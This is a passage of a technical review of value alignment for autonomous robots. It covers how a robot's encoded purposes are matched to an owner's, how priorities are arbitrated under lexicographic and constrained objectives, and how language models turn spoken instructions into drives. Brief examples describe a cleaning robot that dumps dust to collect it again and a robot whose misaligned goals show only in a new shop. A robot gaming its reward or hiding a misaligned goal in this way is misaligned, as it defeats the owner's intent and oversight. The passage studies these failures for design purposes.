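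the largest p for which p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

The left-hand side of the inequality measures how far the success rate p is from the success rate q. It is zero when p and q are equal, so a sensor that reveals nothing cannot improve on q.

Suppose a banana on the bench is equally likely to be real or plastic, and the robot earns 1 for putting it in the right place and 0 otherwise. Guessing earns it q = 0.5 on average. The camera provides 0 bits of information about whether the banana is real, so the bound stays at 0.5. A scale that displays only "heavy" or "light", and is wrong 6.7% of the time, provides about 0.65 bits. The bound is then 0.933, which the robot can reach by acting on the scale's reading. In other problems the bound may be higher than any robot can reach.

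Majumdar and colleagues extend the bound to sequences of decisions and apply it to tasks such as catching a falling object and avoiding obstacles with a noisy depth sensor. Designers can also use the bound to compare sensors for a given task. If some policy using one sensor scores above the upper bound for another, the first sensor is provably better for that task.

A robot can sometimes perform well with a sensor that fails the sensing condition. If the staff always hang the plastic banana on the left-hand hook, a robot that takes the one on the right will succeed without being able to tell the real banana from the plastic one. In the bound, q is already close to 1. The robot's goal still doesn't match the owner's, but nobody will notice until someone swaps the bananas.

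### Matching utilities as well as sets

The condition for a match compares only which states belong to each purpose, which is not enough if a purpose includes outcomes to avoid. Suppose the owner gives a utility of 1 to a crate with only the real banana, −2 to any crate containing the plastic one, and 0 to an empty crate. By the published definition, P then contains all three non-empty crates, including the two the owner wants to avoid.

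The camera-only robot now passes the test. It translates a count of 0 to a point outside P and counts of 1 and 2 to points inside it, which agrees with the owner in all four states. But it still can't distinguish the real banana, which the owner wants, from the plastic one, which the owner wants to keep out. Even a robot with a scale can pass the test and be badly wrong. If its alignment function swaps (1, 150 g) and (1, 30 g), the sets match, but the robot inherits a utility of 1 for the plastic banana and −2 for the real one.

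The designer can rule out both errors by requiring that utilities match:

for all s: u(a(C(s))) = u(H(s))

This implies that the sets match, because a point is in P exactly when its utility is not zero. The sensing condition also becomes stricter, because states that the robot encodes alike must have the same utility. The camera-only robot does not satisfy this version.

Matching P⁺ and P⁻ separately is less demanding and ensures that every utility has the right sign. But a utility can still have the wrong size, and this error may not affect the robot's behaviour until the robot moves to another domain.

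### From one domain to the next

A robot carries the same mission from domain to domain, so its alignment function has to work in all of them. Suppose the owner wants a crate that contains a real banana and nothing plastic, and the robot has only its camera. It can match this purpose in a kitchen where every banana is real by accepting a count of 1, and in a photographer's studio where every banana is plastic by never accepting a banana. Each domain satisfies the sensing condition by itself, but no single mission works in both, because a(1) would have to be in P in the kitchen and outside P in the studio. The sensing condition must therefore hold across the states of all the domains together. The designer could add the domain's name to the encoding, but only for domains that somebody has foreseen.

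*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) defines a robot that maximises its own reward as exactly aligned in an environment if every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward function is also optimal under the person's. This is looser than requiring identical reward functions, since doubling every reward doesn't change how the robot behaves. The definition also makes alignment depend on the environment.

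In the earlier example, the robot could work carefully, which left the fruit sorted and intact in 70% of trials and crushed some in 2%, or work fast, for which the figures were 60% and 30%. The owner's utilities are again 1 for sorted, intact fruit and −2 for crushed fruit, but the robot's are 1 and −0.1. In a second shop with different crates, working fast leaves the fruit sorted and intact in 75% of trials and crushes some in the other 25%, while working carefully gives the same results as before.

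| Way of working | Owner's expected utility | Robot's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully, in either shop | 0.66 | 0.698 |
| Fast, in the first shop | 0 | 0.57 |
| Fast, in the second shop | 0.25 | 0.725 |

The robot works carefully in the first shop, as the owner would want, but works fast in the second. Its utilities are the same in both, so an owner who had watched it only in the first shop would have had no reason to expect the change.

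Brown and colleagues propose a "driver's test" that checks alignment with a small number of questions. In its simplest form, the tester asks for the weights the robot attaches to features that it shares with the person. Let w₁ be its weight for sorted fruit and w₂ its weight for crushed fruit. In the second shop the robot prefers careful work if

0.70w₁ + 0.02w₂ > 0.75w₁ + 0.25w₂

With w₁ = 1, this holds when w₂ is below about −0.22, so −2 passes and −0.1 fails. A longer task gives many such inequalities, each comparing an action that is best for the person with one that is not. The tester can check the robot's weights against them without working out its whole policy.

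The inequalities have to be strict because every action, including careful work, is optimal for a robot whose weights are both zero. For the same reason, good behaviour during a trial does not prove that a robot is aligned. According to Brown and colleagues, nobody can verify exact alignment by asking only which actions a robot would take. They also prove that, under certain conditions, someone who can construct the test environments needs only two to verify alignment across an infinite family of environments.

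The driver's test is valid only if the robot and the person share the relevant features. If the robot can only count banana-shaped objects, no choice of weights can express a preference for the real banana. A designer therefore has to check the sensing condition before testing the weights.

### Partial matches

An owner often doesn't need the robot's goal to be identical to their own. Suppose the owner accepts six arrangements of the fruit as sorted, but the robot recognises only one, with the pears on the left, the limes in the middle and the plums on the right. The robot is not triangularly aligned, but its goal is a non-empty part of the owner's, which is enough for an owner who needs just one good outcome. Brown and colleagues' definition is similarly one-sided, since the robot's optimal policies must all be acceptable to the person but need not include every acceptable policy. An owner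 who wants the robot to master all six arrangements does need the goals to be identical.

Baldassarre and colleagues accept that a partial match may serve the user well enough and suggest developing metrics for the overlap. Two fractions would cover the cases above. One is the share of the robot's goal states that the owner accepts, which is 1 for this robot. The other is the share of the owner's goal states that the robot recognises, which is 1/6. Merging them into one number would hide whether the robot is too strict or too lenient. Leniency is usually more dangerous because the robot then treats unacceptable states as success.

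*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) likewise treats alignment as a matter of degree. It notes that the effect of an imperfect match depends on how one representation maps to the other, for example on whether the mapping preserves order. If a robot records the square of the sorted share, it gets 0.34 where the owner gets 7/12. But the robot still ranks better-sorted states higher and reaches 1 only when the job is done, so it still works toward finishing the job.

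### Three ways to obtain a match

Baldassarre and colleagues describe three ways to match the robot's purpose to the person's. A designer can hardwire the purpose as a need, the person and the robot can express it in a shared language, or the robot can infer it from examples.

Hardwiring gives the designer the most control, because the encoding and the utilities are written down and can be inspected. It typically fails when the designer leaves something out. Bobu and colleagues cite the standard example of a robot that is rewarded for the dust it collects, so it dumps the dust on the floor to sweep it up again. The representation includes collected dust but not the dust the robot puts back. They consider it impossible to list in advance everything a person may care about, and a designer who has never thought about plastic bananas will not write a feature that detects them. Hardwiring also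 can't cover requests the owner thinks of after buying the robot.

With a shared language, the person's encoding space and the robot's are the same, so a(e′) = e′ and the condition for a match becomes

for all s: H(s) is in P if and only if C(s) is in P

A shared space removes the risk of mistranslation, but the person and the robot may still connect the same words to different states. Baldassarre and colleagues name natural language as perhaps the only existing example of such a space, and warn that it is ambiguous and partly subjective. If the owner asks for "ripe bananas in the crate" and means yellow ones, but the robot's classifier counts only bananas with brown spots as ripe, the robot may put the wrong bananas in the crate.

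In the language-based system of Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues, the user decides when the robot has understood. They tested this step by measuring how similar sentences were in meaning. Two identical sentences get the maximum score of 1 even if the user and the robot apply them to different bananas, so the score cannot detect this kind of failure. The system can also reply that a purpose is impossible given the robot's perceptions, which is sensible when the sensing condition fails, but this reply is based on a language model's judgement rather than a comparison of states.

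With learning from examples, the owner doesn't have to put the purpose into words. When this method fails, it is usually because many missions fit the same examples. If a domain has N states and the owner has labelled m of them as acceptable or unacceptable, 2^(N − m) state-goals agree with the labels. The banana crate has four states and two labels, so four state-goals fit. If the owner shows only acceptable states, a mission in which every state is acceptable will always fit, so the owner has to show some unacceptable states too.

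The robot's learning method then chooses among the missions that fit, possibly based on a coincidence. If the pears happened to be in the left crate in every example, the robot may learn that they belong there. Bobu and colleagues call such coincidences spurious correlations and warn that they can lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour when conditions change.

More human guidance can help, but Bobu and colleagues found few studies that measure alignment between representations. In one, combining people's task data with auxiliary training tasks improved alignment by up to 60% compared with raw observations. In another, features that a person had taught the robot one at a time had a third of the alignment error of raw observations, but this advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy. Bobu and colleagues conclude that better-structured representations generally improve alignment but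 require more human effort.

Whichever route they take, designers can't check every state. Twelve fruits that can each be on the bench or in one of three crates have 4¹², or about 16.8 million, arrangements. If the owner and the robot agree on 300 arrangements drawn at random, the owner can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most about 1% of all arrangements, but that could still be about 168,000. Random draws are also unlikely to include the most informative cases. A designer can make better use of the owner's time by choosing states close to the boundary of the goal, such as a single plum among the limes, a pear hidden behind a crate, or a plastic banana in place of a real one.

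## Setting priorities when purposes conflict

A robot can understand each of its purposes exactly as its owner does and still have to choose between them. If the fruit robot's battery falls to 20% with half a delivery on the bench, it can't both sort and charge. Arbitration is the rule that settles such choices. (Mixing a person's commands with the robot's own is also arbitration, but calls for other methods.)

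### Three arbitration rules

Baldassarre and colleagues describe a strict hierarchy, a weighted sum and a random choice. In a strict hierarchy, the designer ranks the purposes, and the robot turns to a lower one only when every higher one is satisfied. If Dᵢ is the drive of purpose i, with 1 as the most important, the rule is

pursue purpose k, where k is the smallest i with Dᵢ > 0

A weighted sum lets a gain in one purpose make up for a loss in another. The robot first combines the encoding spaces of its purposes into a motivational space, E′₁ × E′₂ × … × E′ₙ. One point m in this space describes how things stand for every purpose at once, such as three fruits out of place and a battery at 0.2. Each purpose has a priority wᵢ, a positive number, and the total utility is

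U(m) = w₁u₁(e₁) + w₂u₂(e₂) + … + wₙuₙ(eₙ)

where eᵢ is the encoding for purpose i and uᵢ its utility function. This suits purposes that the robot can serve together, for instance if it can sort fruit while plugged in.

For purposes that exclude each other, Baldassarre and colleagues also suggest a random choice by the softmax function:

Prob(i) = exp(βwᵢUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βwⱼUⱼ)

Here Uᵢ is the current utility of purpose i. When β is zero, the robot is equally likely to pick any purpose, and as β grows it picks the one with the highest weighted utility more often. The randomness gives a learning robot some practice at purposes it would otherwise neglect.

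### Changing priorities and leaving utilities alone

An owner who wants the robot to give less weight to one purpose could lower either that purpose's priority or its utilities. Baldassarre and colleagues recommend changing the priority, because utilities are meant for comparing outcomes within a purpose.

Suppose sorted, intact fruit has a utility of 1 and crushed fruit −2, and the owner wants sorting to count for half as much. Halving the priority turns these into 0.5 and −1, so crushing fruit is still twice as bad as sorting it is good. If the owner halves only the utility of sorted fruit, crushing fruit becomes four times as bad as sorting it is good, and the robot handles fruit more cautiously than the owner intended. Halving both utilities has the same effect as halving the priority, because only the product of priority and utility matters. The recommendation to change the priority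 therefore guards against changing the utilities unevenly.

However, a priority also multiplies penalties. If an owner cuts the priority of sorting to a tenth because the shop is quiet, the penalty for crushing a plum also falls to a tenth. The designer can prevent this by making "don't crush fruit" a separate purpose with its own priority.

### Visiting by day and charging in between

In the scenario where the robot visits a person by day and neglects its battery, the visiting mission starts with a priority of 10, which the user later lowers to 5. The need for energy stays at priority 2. Baldassarre and colleagues give no numbers for the utilities and say only that charging is worth more as the battery empties.

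Let a visit have a utility of 1 and charging a utility of 5(1 − b), where b is the battery level from 0 to 1. Under the first setting, a visit has a weighted utility of 10 × 1 = 10 and charging has 2 × 5(1 − b) = 10(1 − b). The weighted utility of charging stays below 10 until the battery is flat, so the robot never recharges by day. Under the second setting, a visit has a weighted utility of 5, so the robot recharges when 10(1 − b) > 5, which means below half charge. This is the improvement the scenario describes.

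It depends entirely on the 5 in the utility of charging. If both utilities have a maximum of 1, charging is worth at most 2 × 1 = 2, which is less than a visit under either setting.

| Utilities | Visits have priority 10 | Visits have priority 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Visit 1, charging 5(1 − b) | Never recharges by day | Recharges below half charge |
| Both capped at 1 | Never recharges by day | Never recharges by day |

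Priorities of 5 and 2 therefore mean nothing until somebody fixes the scale of the utilities. A user who sees only the priorities can't tell which row of the table applies.

The night-time settings have a similar problem. One part of the scenario description gives night visits a priority of 10, and another gives them a priority of zero. This makes no difference at first, because a visit at night has no utility. But once the user adds a penalty for approaching a sleeping person, a priority of zero would cancel that penalty.

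Romero, Bellas and colleagues (2020), in *Motivation as a tool for designing lifelong learning robots*, put all drives on the same scale, from 0 to 1. A real two-armed Baxter robot assembled parts, served human operators, and switched on a lamp when its cameras needed light. The lamp represented an energy supply. The weights were 0.85 for assembly, 0.95 for serving operators and 1.0 for light, and the robot pursued the relevant goal with the highest weighted drive. Romero and colleagues compared seven sets of weights. When assembly had a higher weight than serving operators, the robot ignored them. When assembly had a higher weight than light, the robot put together only two parts before it could no longer see well enough to work.

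They conclude that only the order of the weights matters. That is true if every drive is either 0 or 1, but their light drive rises gradually. With the assembly drive at its maximum and nobody else present, the light drive takes over at 0.85. If the weight for assembly were 0.5, the order would be the same, but the robot would turn on the lamp much earlier.

### Whether a safety rule can have a weight

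Suppose the visiting robot chooses by softmax under the second setting, with β = 1 and the battery at 0.2. Charging has a weighted utility of 8 and a visit has 5, so the probability of charging is

exp(8) / (exp(8) + exp(5)) ≈ 0.953

or about 95%. If it faces 20 such choices, the chance of at least one wrong one is 1 − 0.953²⁰, or about 62%. For a battery that may be tolerable, since the robot can charge at the next opportunity. It is not tolerable for a rule against swinging crates over people's heads.

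A larger priority reduces the probability of a wrong choice but never makes it zero. A gap of 13.8 between the weighted utilities lowers it to one in a million. At that probability, a fruit robot that makes ten choices a minute, eight hours a day, 300 days a year, would make 1.44 million choices a year and have a 76% chance of breaking the rule at least once in that time.

A weighted sum involves no random choice, but it allows other gains to outweigh safety. If an injury has a weighted utility of −1000 and a sorted crate has 1, the robot will accept an extra injury risk of 0.1% for anything worth more than one crate. The visiting robot has the same problem. If approaching a sleeper has a utility of −1, the mission has a priority of 5, and the only charger is beside the bed, charging there is worth 10(1 − b) − 5, which is positive when the battery is below half charge. The robot then disturbs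 the sleeper, as it did before the user added the penalty.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, examine what follows if people refuse to set any such price. Their "Safety First" axiom holds that any gamble with some probability of a disastrous outcome, however small, is worse than every safe option. They prove that no single utility number can represent this preference. To see why, give a good safe outcome a utility of 10, a dull one 1, and the disaster −D. A gamble that ends in disaster with probability ε and otherwise yields the good outcome has an expected utility of

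10 − ε(10 + D)

This exceeds 1 whenever ε is below 9/(10 + D). If D is one million, the robot takes the gamble when the risk is below about nine in a million. A larger D lowers this threshold, but the threshold stays above zero for any finite D.

The robot instead needs two numbers for each option, its probability of safety and its ordinary utility. It compares options by probability of safety and uses utility only to break ties. This is a lexicographic order, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. A lexicographic MDP ranks policies this way, using a list of rewards rather than a single one.

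### A top priority that is never fully met

A strict priority order can keep the robot from ever acting on its lower priorities. Every movement of the fruit robot's arm carries more risk to people nearby than staying parked, so if safety always comes first, the robot stays parked. If charging ranks first and only a full battery satisfies it, the robot will leave the charger and turn back as soon as its battery drops to 99.9%. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only where people will allow no trade-off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

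The usual reply is to add a threshold. The designer can declare the need for energy satisfied above 20% charge, so that the robot is free to work. (A robot that stopped charging at 20% would soon be back, so it should continue to some higher level, such as 80%.) For policies in general, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, use this definition:

Πᵢ₊₁ = { π in Πᵢ : (best Jᵢ in Πᵢ) − Jᵢ(π) ≤ εᵢ }

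Here Jᵢ(π) measures how well policy π does on objective i, and Πᵢ is the set of policies still allowed when the robot reaches that objective. The robot keeps every policy in Πᵢ whose score is within a slack εᵢ of the best, then uses lower-priority objectives to choose among them.

A constrained MDP uses a fixed limit instead. The robot maximises its expected reward, subject to an expected cost of at most d.

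In the second shop from the alignment example, working carefully left the fruit sorted and intact in 70% of trials and crushed some in 2%, while working fast gave rates of 75% and 25%. A strict order that puts intact fruit first always chooses careful work. If the owner instead sets a constraint that accepts crushed fruit in up to 10% of trials, the best policy is to work fast in about 35% of trials, chosen at random, which raises the share of successful trials to 71.7%. A lexicographic order with a slack of 8 percentage points gives the same result, because it lets the crushing rate rise from its minimum of 2% to 10%. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites Pineda and colleagues, who showed more generally that a constrained MDP can be rewritten as a series of lexicographic problems with slack.

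A fixed limit and a slack differ when conditions change. Suppose a delivery of soft figs means the robot will crush fruit in at least 12% of trials under any policy. No policy then meets the fixed limit of 10%, so the robot has to stop or ask for help. With the slack, the robot carries on and may crush fruit in up to 20% of trials. The fixed limit is usually better for a safety rule because people can see when it can't be met.

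Constrained MDPs have drawbacks too. As Shakerinava and colleagues point out, the best policy may have to act at random, as in the example, and may depend on where the robot starts. A finite lexicographic MDP without slack always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, provided that later rewards are discounted. The limit d also applies only to an average, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular crate. A rule that must hold every time needs a separate layer to enforce it.

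### Learning under limits and strict orders

Robots commonly learn to respect a limit by putting a temporary price on the cost. They maximise

expected reward − λ(expected cost − d)

and the training algorithm raises the price λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Unlike a priority, this price comes from the limit, so nobody has to guess it.

The robot also has to estimate future reward and safety from limited experience. Designers often train several estimators and use the most pessimistic estimate, but Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026) warn in *COP-Q* that pessimism about a total does not guarantee pessimism about safety. Suppose one estimator gives an action 10 for the task and 3 for safety, and another gives it 5 and 7. Their totals are 13 and 12. A robot that selects the lower total uses the second estimator's safety score of 7, the more optimistic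 of the two.

COP-Q instead first makes only the safety estimate cautious. It then uses the correlation between errors in the safety and task estimates to avoid needless pessimism about the task. Li and colleagues tested it only on simulated walking and navigating robots. They report strong safety and say it learned about as fast as comparable methods, or faster.

Qiu and colleagues find thresholds awkward for strict priority orders because designers must know the scale of each reward and retune repeatedly. By default, their method allows no slack. At each learning step, it looks for the policy change that most helps the lowest-ranked task without, to a first approximation, harming any higher-ranked task. Sometimes no such change exists, and a top priority blocks learning much as it blocks action. The algorithm then sets aside the lowest task and tries again with the rest. In a simulated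 two-dimensional navigation problem, it outperformed two earlier lexicographic methods.

When a need has a clear physical limit, a designer may be able to make meeting it a fixed requirement instead of weighing it against other goals. *meSch* (Naveed, Dang and colleagues, 2024) schedules a team of robots that share one charging station so that each returns in time, only one charges at once, and no task, however valuable, can postpone a return. The paper shows that this works under stated assumptions about the robots and reports tests in simulation and on hardware.

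### Orders that depend on the situation

An owner may want the fruit robot to put speed first in the back room and keeping clear of people first in the customer area. In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) found that combining priority orders that are each sensible on their own can trap a robot in a loop. If the quickest route to the van crosses the customer area, the back-room order sends the robot through the door and the customer-area order sends it back.

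The planner computes a policy for each context, combines the policies, and looks for states from which the robot can never reach its goal. If it finds any, it replans the less important contexts while keeping the actions in the more important ones fixed. Without this replanning, conflict rates in three simulated domains ranged from 7% to 34%, and the robot reached its goal in 83% to 95% of trials. With it, there were no conflicts and the robot always reached its goal. A TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, also needed the replanning to complete a delivery in an indoor test.

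These results apply to a robot that knows which context it is in. When the simulated taxi had to infer the contexts from ten expert demonstrations, it reached its goal only 63% of the time, even though its policy contained no loops.

### Who may change the priorities

In the purpose framework, the designer hardwires the priorities of needs, and users set the priorities of their missions. But because priorities are relative, a user can disable a need without changing its priority, by giving a mission a high enough one, as in the first setting of the visiting robot. The designer can prevent this by capping mission priorities. With the utilities above, charging is worth 8 when the battery is at 20%, so a cap just below 8 on the priority of visits guarantees that the robot prefers charging at or below that level.

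Baldassarre and colleagues also suggest that the robot could adjust priorities itself, based on what is feasible or has recently succeeded. This makes sense for missions, since there is little point in persisting with a jammed crate, but it is risky for needs. A robot that kept failing to dock would lower the priority of charging just as its battery ran out.

Even a person who is entitled to change a robot's priorities may not succeed if its planner is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and has no explicit priority to edit. Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested ten such models, mostly small ones, in *RobotValues*, using more than 8,000 computer-generated household scenes. In each scene, the model chose between actions that served different values, such as safety, privacy or efficiency. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with their default choice, the models complied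 in only 13% to 25% of cases. Random choice would have scored about 20%. Misunderstanding the options explains only part of this, because compliance stayed below 30% even when the model had correctly identified which value an action served.

Training on such instructions raised one model's compliance in conflicting cases from 18% to 78%, but a user's change of priority would still have no effect roughly one time in five. The study did not include the largest current models, which may follow such instructions better.

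### When two users disagree

Adding up two users' utilities raises the problem of scale again. If a shop worker gives 1 to having the pears on the left and the owner gives 10 to having them on the right, the owner may care ten times as much or may just use bigger numbers. A fixed ranking of users avoids the comparison, but it lets the higher-ranked user's slightest preference override the lower-ranked user's strongest objection.

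Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, have the robot weigh reasons. In their case study, a robot tests the physical condition of an older person, and a caregiver and the person tested can disagree about what it should do, such as whether to repeat a test. Each option and each reason starts with a score from 0 to 1. If E is the total strength of the reasons for an option minus that of the reasons against it, an option with starting score t ends with a strength of

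t + (1 − t) × E²/(1 + E²) if E is positive

t − t × E²/(1 + E²) otherwise

Suppose "repeat" and "don't repeat" both start at 0.5, and each person offers one supporting reason of strength 0.6. Both options end at 0.63. Civit and colleagues suggest that in a tie the robot could ask the users for more information. If the robot then detects a risk of falling, and this counts as a reason of strength 0.8 against repeating, "repeat" drops to 0.48 and the robot doesn't repeat the test.

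The users can see why the robot decided as it did, and a new reason takes effect without retraining. But the caregiver could add three more reasons of strength 0.6, which would raise "repeat" to 0.86 despite the risk. The method still trades safety off against other goals, and here a user can outweigh it by adding enough reasons. A designer could instead treat a high risk of falling as a constraint that removes the option before the robot weighs anyone's reasons.

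A second person may also interrupt a robot that is already working for someone else. *COMMET* (2025) treats this as one of several kinds of conflict in household tasks. A language model uses earlier cases and the urgency of the situation to predict how the robot's user would want the conflict resolved. The second person's request therefore counts only as much as the user would want, which may be right when a guest asks for a drink but not when a guest asks the robot to stop filming.

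## Turning a spoken instruction into goals the robot can learn

When a shop owner says "sort the fruit", a robot can acquire the right mission and give it the right priority but still not know what to do. It has to work out which states of that shop's back room would fulfil the mission, which roboticists call grounding. It also has to learn movements that reliably produce those states, which they call competence acquisition.

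A robot has to repeat the grounding in each new domain. Romero and colleagues showed this with the Baxter robot that switched on a lamp when its cameras needed light. When the experimenters took away the lamp's button, the robot still needed light, so it used a different skill to pursue the only other goal it had linked to light, which was asking a person for help.

### Drives that make a robot explore

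That experiment used the motivational system of e-MDB (the epistemic Multilevel Darwinist Brain), a cognitive architecture developed at the Universidade da Coruña in Spain. A cognitive architecture is the software that connects a robot's perception, memory, learning and choice of actions. In e-MDB, if x is the present value of some quantity, such as battery charge, and n is the value that satisfies the need, the drive is

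D = f(x − n)

where the designer chooses the function f. A goal is then any state in the present domain that lowers a drive when the robot reaches it, and the size of the reduction is the state's utility. The expected utility of some other state is this utility multiplied by the probability of reaching the goal from there. If a full crate of pears would lower the sorting drive by 0.5, and the robot succeeds 60% of the time from where it stands, its present state has an expected utility of 0.3. This number rises along any good path to the goal, so a robot that has learned it can pick the next move by looking for a higher value.

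A newly delivered robot has nothing to look for, because it has never filled a crate. Romero and colleagues therefore add cognitive drives, their form of intrinsic motivation, to the operational drives that serve its purposes. One is for novelty. For a state s that the robot could visit next, it equals

1 − (1/M) × the sum of dist(s, sᵢ)ⁿ over the last M states visited

where dist is the distance between two states and n adjusts how much distant states count. The drive is lowest for states unlike those the robot has just been in, so the robot heads for them.

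Another cognitive drive, effectance, turns a change the robot did not predict into a temporary goal, which lasts until the robot can produce the change reliably. While the Baxter was seeking novelty, its arm happened to knock an orange block. The robot practised until it could push the block consistently, then dropped the goal and went back to exploring. Later, a green block ended up between its gripper pads and a built-in reflex closed them. The robot learned to grasp through the same process.

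Neither drive distinguishes useful discoveries from useless ones, so if the fruit robot bumped the till once and the drawer sprang open, it could start practising with the drawer. Romero and colleagues also gave effectance a higher weight than assembly, the robot's main task. Since the robot pursues the most active goal, a surprising enough event could interrupt its work. An owner who wants the robot to explore only during quiet hours would need to give the cognitive drives much lower weights.

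### Chains of sub-goals

Most missions take several steps, and the robot has to discover those too. e-MDB stores its knowledge as a graph in which activation flows from drives to goals and from goals to sub-goals. A context node links a domain, a class of starting states and a goal to the skill that leads from those states to the goal. The node becomes active only when all three apply, so the robot doesn't try to put a pear in a crate unless it is holding one.

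*Autonomous Generation of Sub-goals for Lifelong Learning in Robots* (Fallas Hernández, Martínez Alonso and colleagues, 2025) gives e-MDB two ways to extend this graph. In the top-down method, once the robot can reliably recognise the states from which it can reach a goal, it makes reaching those states a goal as well. In the bottom-up method, the robot searches what it learned earlier, perhaps for another purpose. If the states that fulfil an old goal contain, or lie within, the starting states for a new one, the robot links the two goals.

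They tested both methods on a task much like the fruit robot's. A robot had to weigh each fruit on a scale and put it in the basket for accepted or rejected fruit. Its eight ready-made skills included picking up a fruit, passing it to the other hand and asking for more fruit. The bottom-up method detected that "scale activated", a goal from an earlier phase, covered the starting states for both accepting and discarding a fruit.

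Using both methods together, the robot needed about 5 steps to classify a fruit, compared with 11 using the top-down method alone. A robot that received a reward after every useful action needed 4. The top-down robot got worse around trial 375, when it had mastered the scale and so lost interest in it. The robot using both methods kept using the scale because it was linked to the final goal. All the runs were simulated, and the robot was learning the order of its skills rather than the skills themselves. It also learned to switch on a light, which was irrelevant to classifying fruit.

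H-GRAIL is another architecture for the same problem, and Romero, Baldassarre and colleagues (2025), in *A Motivational Architecture for Open-Ended Learning Challenges in Robots*, divide its decisions into four levels. At the top, the robot chooses between looking for new goals and getting better at known ones. Below that it picks a goal, then a sequence of sub-goals, and finally the arm movements. It chooses goals by recent progress:

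ΔC = C(t + h) − C(t)

where C(t) is its competence at a goal at time t and h is the time it spent practising. If practice raised its success with pears from 40% to 55%, and with limes from 90% to 92%, it would carry on with pears. It would also give up on a goal that it never gets any better at, which saves time if the goal is impossible.

In the test, a real robot arm could discover six goals using three buttons, a cylinder and boxes. Halfway through each of ten runs, the experimenters removed a button and added a box. H-GRAIL learned faster than two simplified versions of itself and adapted better to the change. It also discovered goals that depend on other goals, such as putting the cylinder in a box, much earlier. But its objective is average competence over all the goals it discovers, so pressing a button counts as much as putting the cylinder in a box, regardless of what a user wants.

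Cartoni and colleagues use the user's purpose to guide the robot's exploration. In their simulated system, a language model takes the purpose and a list of the objects in view, and picks out the relevant objects. The robot's arm then starts near one of them. Its reward has three equal parts: novelty, being within 15 cm of a relevant object, and lifting that object by at least 5 cm. This is why the robot told to "learn to manipulate blue objects" became good at manipulating the blue cube. The method suits purposes that involve handling objects. If the purpose were "leave the blue cube alone" and the model listed the cube as relevant, the robot would earn rewards for picking it up.

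### From speech to drives

All these systems need someone to supply the mission in a form the robot can use. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues use language models for this in their October 2026 system, which feeds into e-MDB. A speech recogniser converts the user's words to text, and a vision-language model can add a description of an image. Three language models then work in sequence.

The first rewrites the request as an unambiguous description. Its prompt lists what the robot can perceive, and it asks the user questions until the user confirms that it has understood the request. The second breaks the description into missions, each with a label and a weight, such as "red apple in hand, 0.2". The third writes a drive for each mission as a line of Python code. The drive must fall smoothly as the robot gets closer to fulfilling the mission and reach zero only when it has done so. e-MDB then treats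 these drives like any others, and the robot finds the goals and skills itself.

The researchers tested the dialogue on three tasks: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders from largest to smallest. They wrote 15 vague instructions for each task, such as "Place the apples where they belong", making 45 in all. The system processed every instruction under four conditions, with or without an image of the intended result and with or without dialogue.

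They compared each resulting description with an ideal one they had written by hand. A separate model turned both texts into lists of numbers, A and B, that represent their meaning, and the score was

A · B / (|A| |B|)

which is 1 for texts with the same meaning and 0 for unrelated ones. The vague instructions scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Without dialogue, an image brought a significant improvement on the apple and sorting tasks, but the descriptions still differed from the ideal. Dialogue raised the scores to consistently high levels on all three tasks, with or without an image. For an earlier text-only version, Cerdas-Vargas, Fallas-Hernández and colleagues, in *Motivational System for the Discovery of Missions in Autonomous Robots* (2025), reported an average of about 0.88 after dialogue.

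When the user and the system could clarify the instruction through dialogue, images mainly shortened the conversation. Clarification took 3 rounds on average with an image and 4.5 without, and some text-only conversations took 11.

These scores measure how closely a description matches one particular text. "Red apple on the right, green apple on the left" shares every word with the reverse arrangement, so a description with the colours swapped could score well and still lead the robot to put both apples on the wrong side. The researchers also wrote the vague instructions themselves to imitate non-experts. Real shopkeepers may be vague in other ways, or confirm a description without reading it closely.

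One expert then judged whether the missions and drives were valid. All the missions generated from the ideal descriptions were valid. With vague instructions, dialogue produced a much higher share of valid missions than no dialogue, although an image without dialogue occasionally did better. The drives worked very well for sorting cylinders but failed for 6 of the 15 stacking instructions. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues blame the failures on ambiguities that the dialogue left unresolved.

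Six failures in 15 instructions are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 20% to 64%. It is also unclear whether stacking is the hardest task. In the 2025 version, stacking had the highest share of valid drives, at 94.3%, and sorting cylinders had the lowest, at 76.2%.

Differences between repeated runs may warn of these failures. The model produced essentially the same drives each time when a description was clear, but often produced different ones when it was ambiguous. A robot could generate the drives several times and check with the user if they differ. This takes little effort and requires no expert, but it would not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

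Finally, they connected the system to a robot that had to put a red cylinder in a box, and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials each, the robot consistently reached the goal in 3 to 4 steps, close to the practical minimum. A robot driven only by novelty needed more steps, but it is a weak baseline because it had been told nothing about the cylinder or the box. A fairer test would compare the generated drives with drives written by an expert, or with a language model that chooses the skills directly.

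The task was also small. In the 2025 version of the test, which ran in simulation, the robot already knew how to pick up the cylinder, place it and press the button. A robot that had only those three skills, chose among them at random and never undid its own progress would take six steps on average to pick up and place the cylinder. The experiment shows that the drives can guide a real architecture, but it hardly tests whether they can guide long or unfamiliar tasks.

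### Checking the apple drives by hand

The drives that Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues publish for the apple task are short enough to check on paper. The drive for "red apple in hand" is

|g − 1| + |x_hand − x_red| + |y_hand − y_red|

where g is 1 if the gripper is holding an object and 0 if it is empty. The drive for the green apple has the same form. The drive for placing the red apple is again max(0, 0.5 − x_red), and the one for the green apple is its mirror image, max(0, x_green − 0.5). The weights are 0.2 for red in hand, 0.4 for red on the right, 0.6 for green in hand and 0.8 for green on the left.

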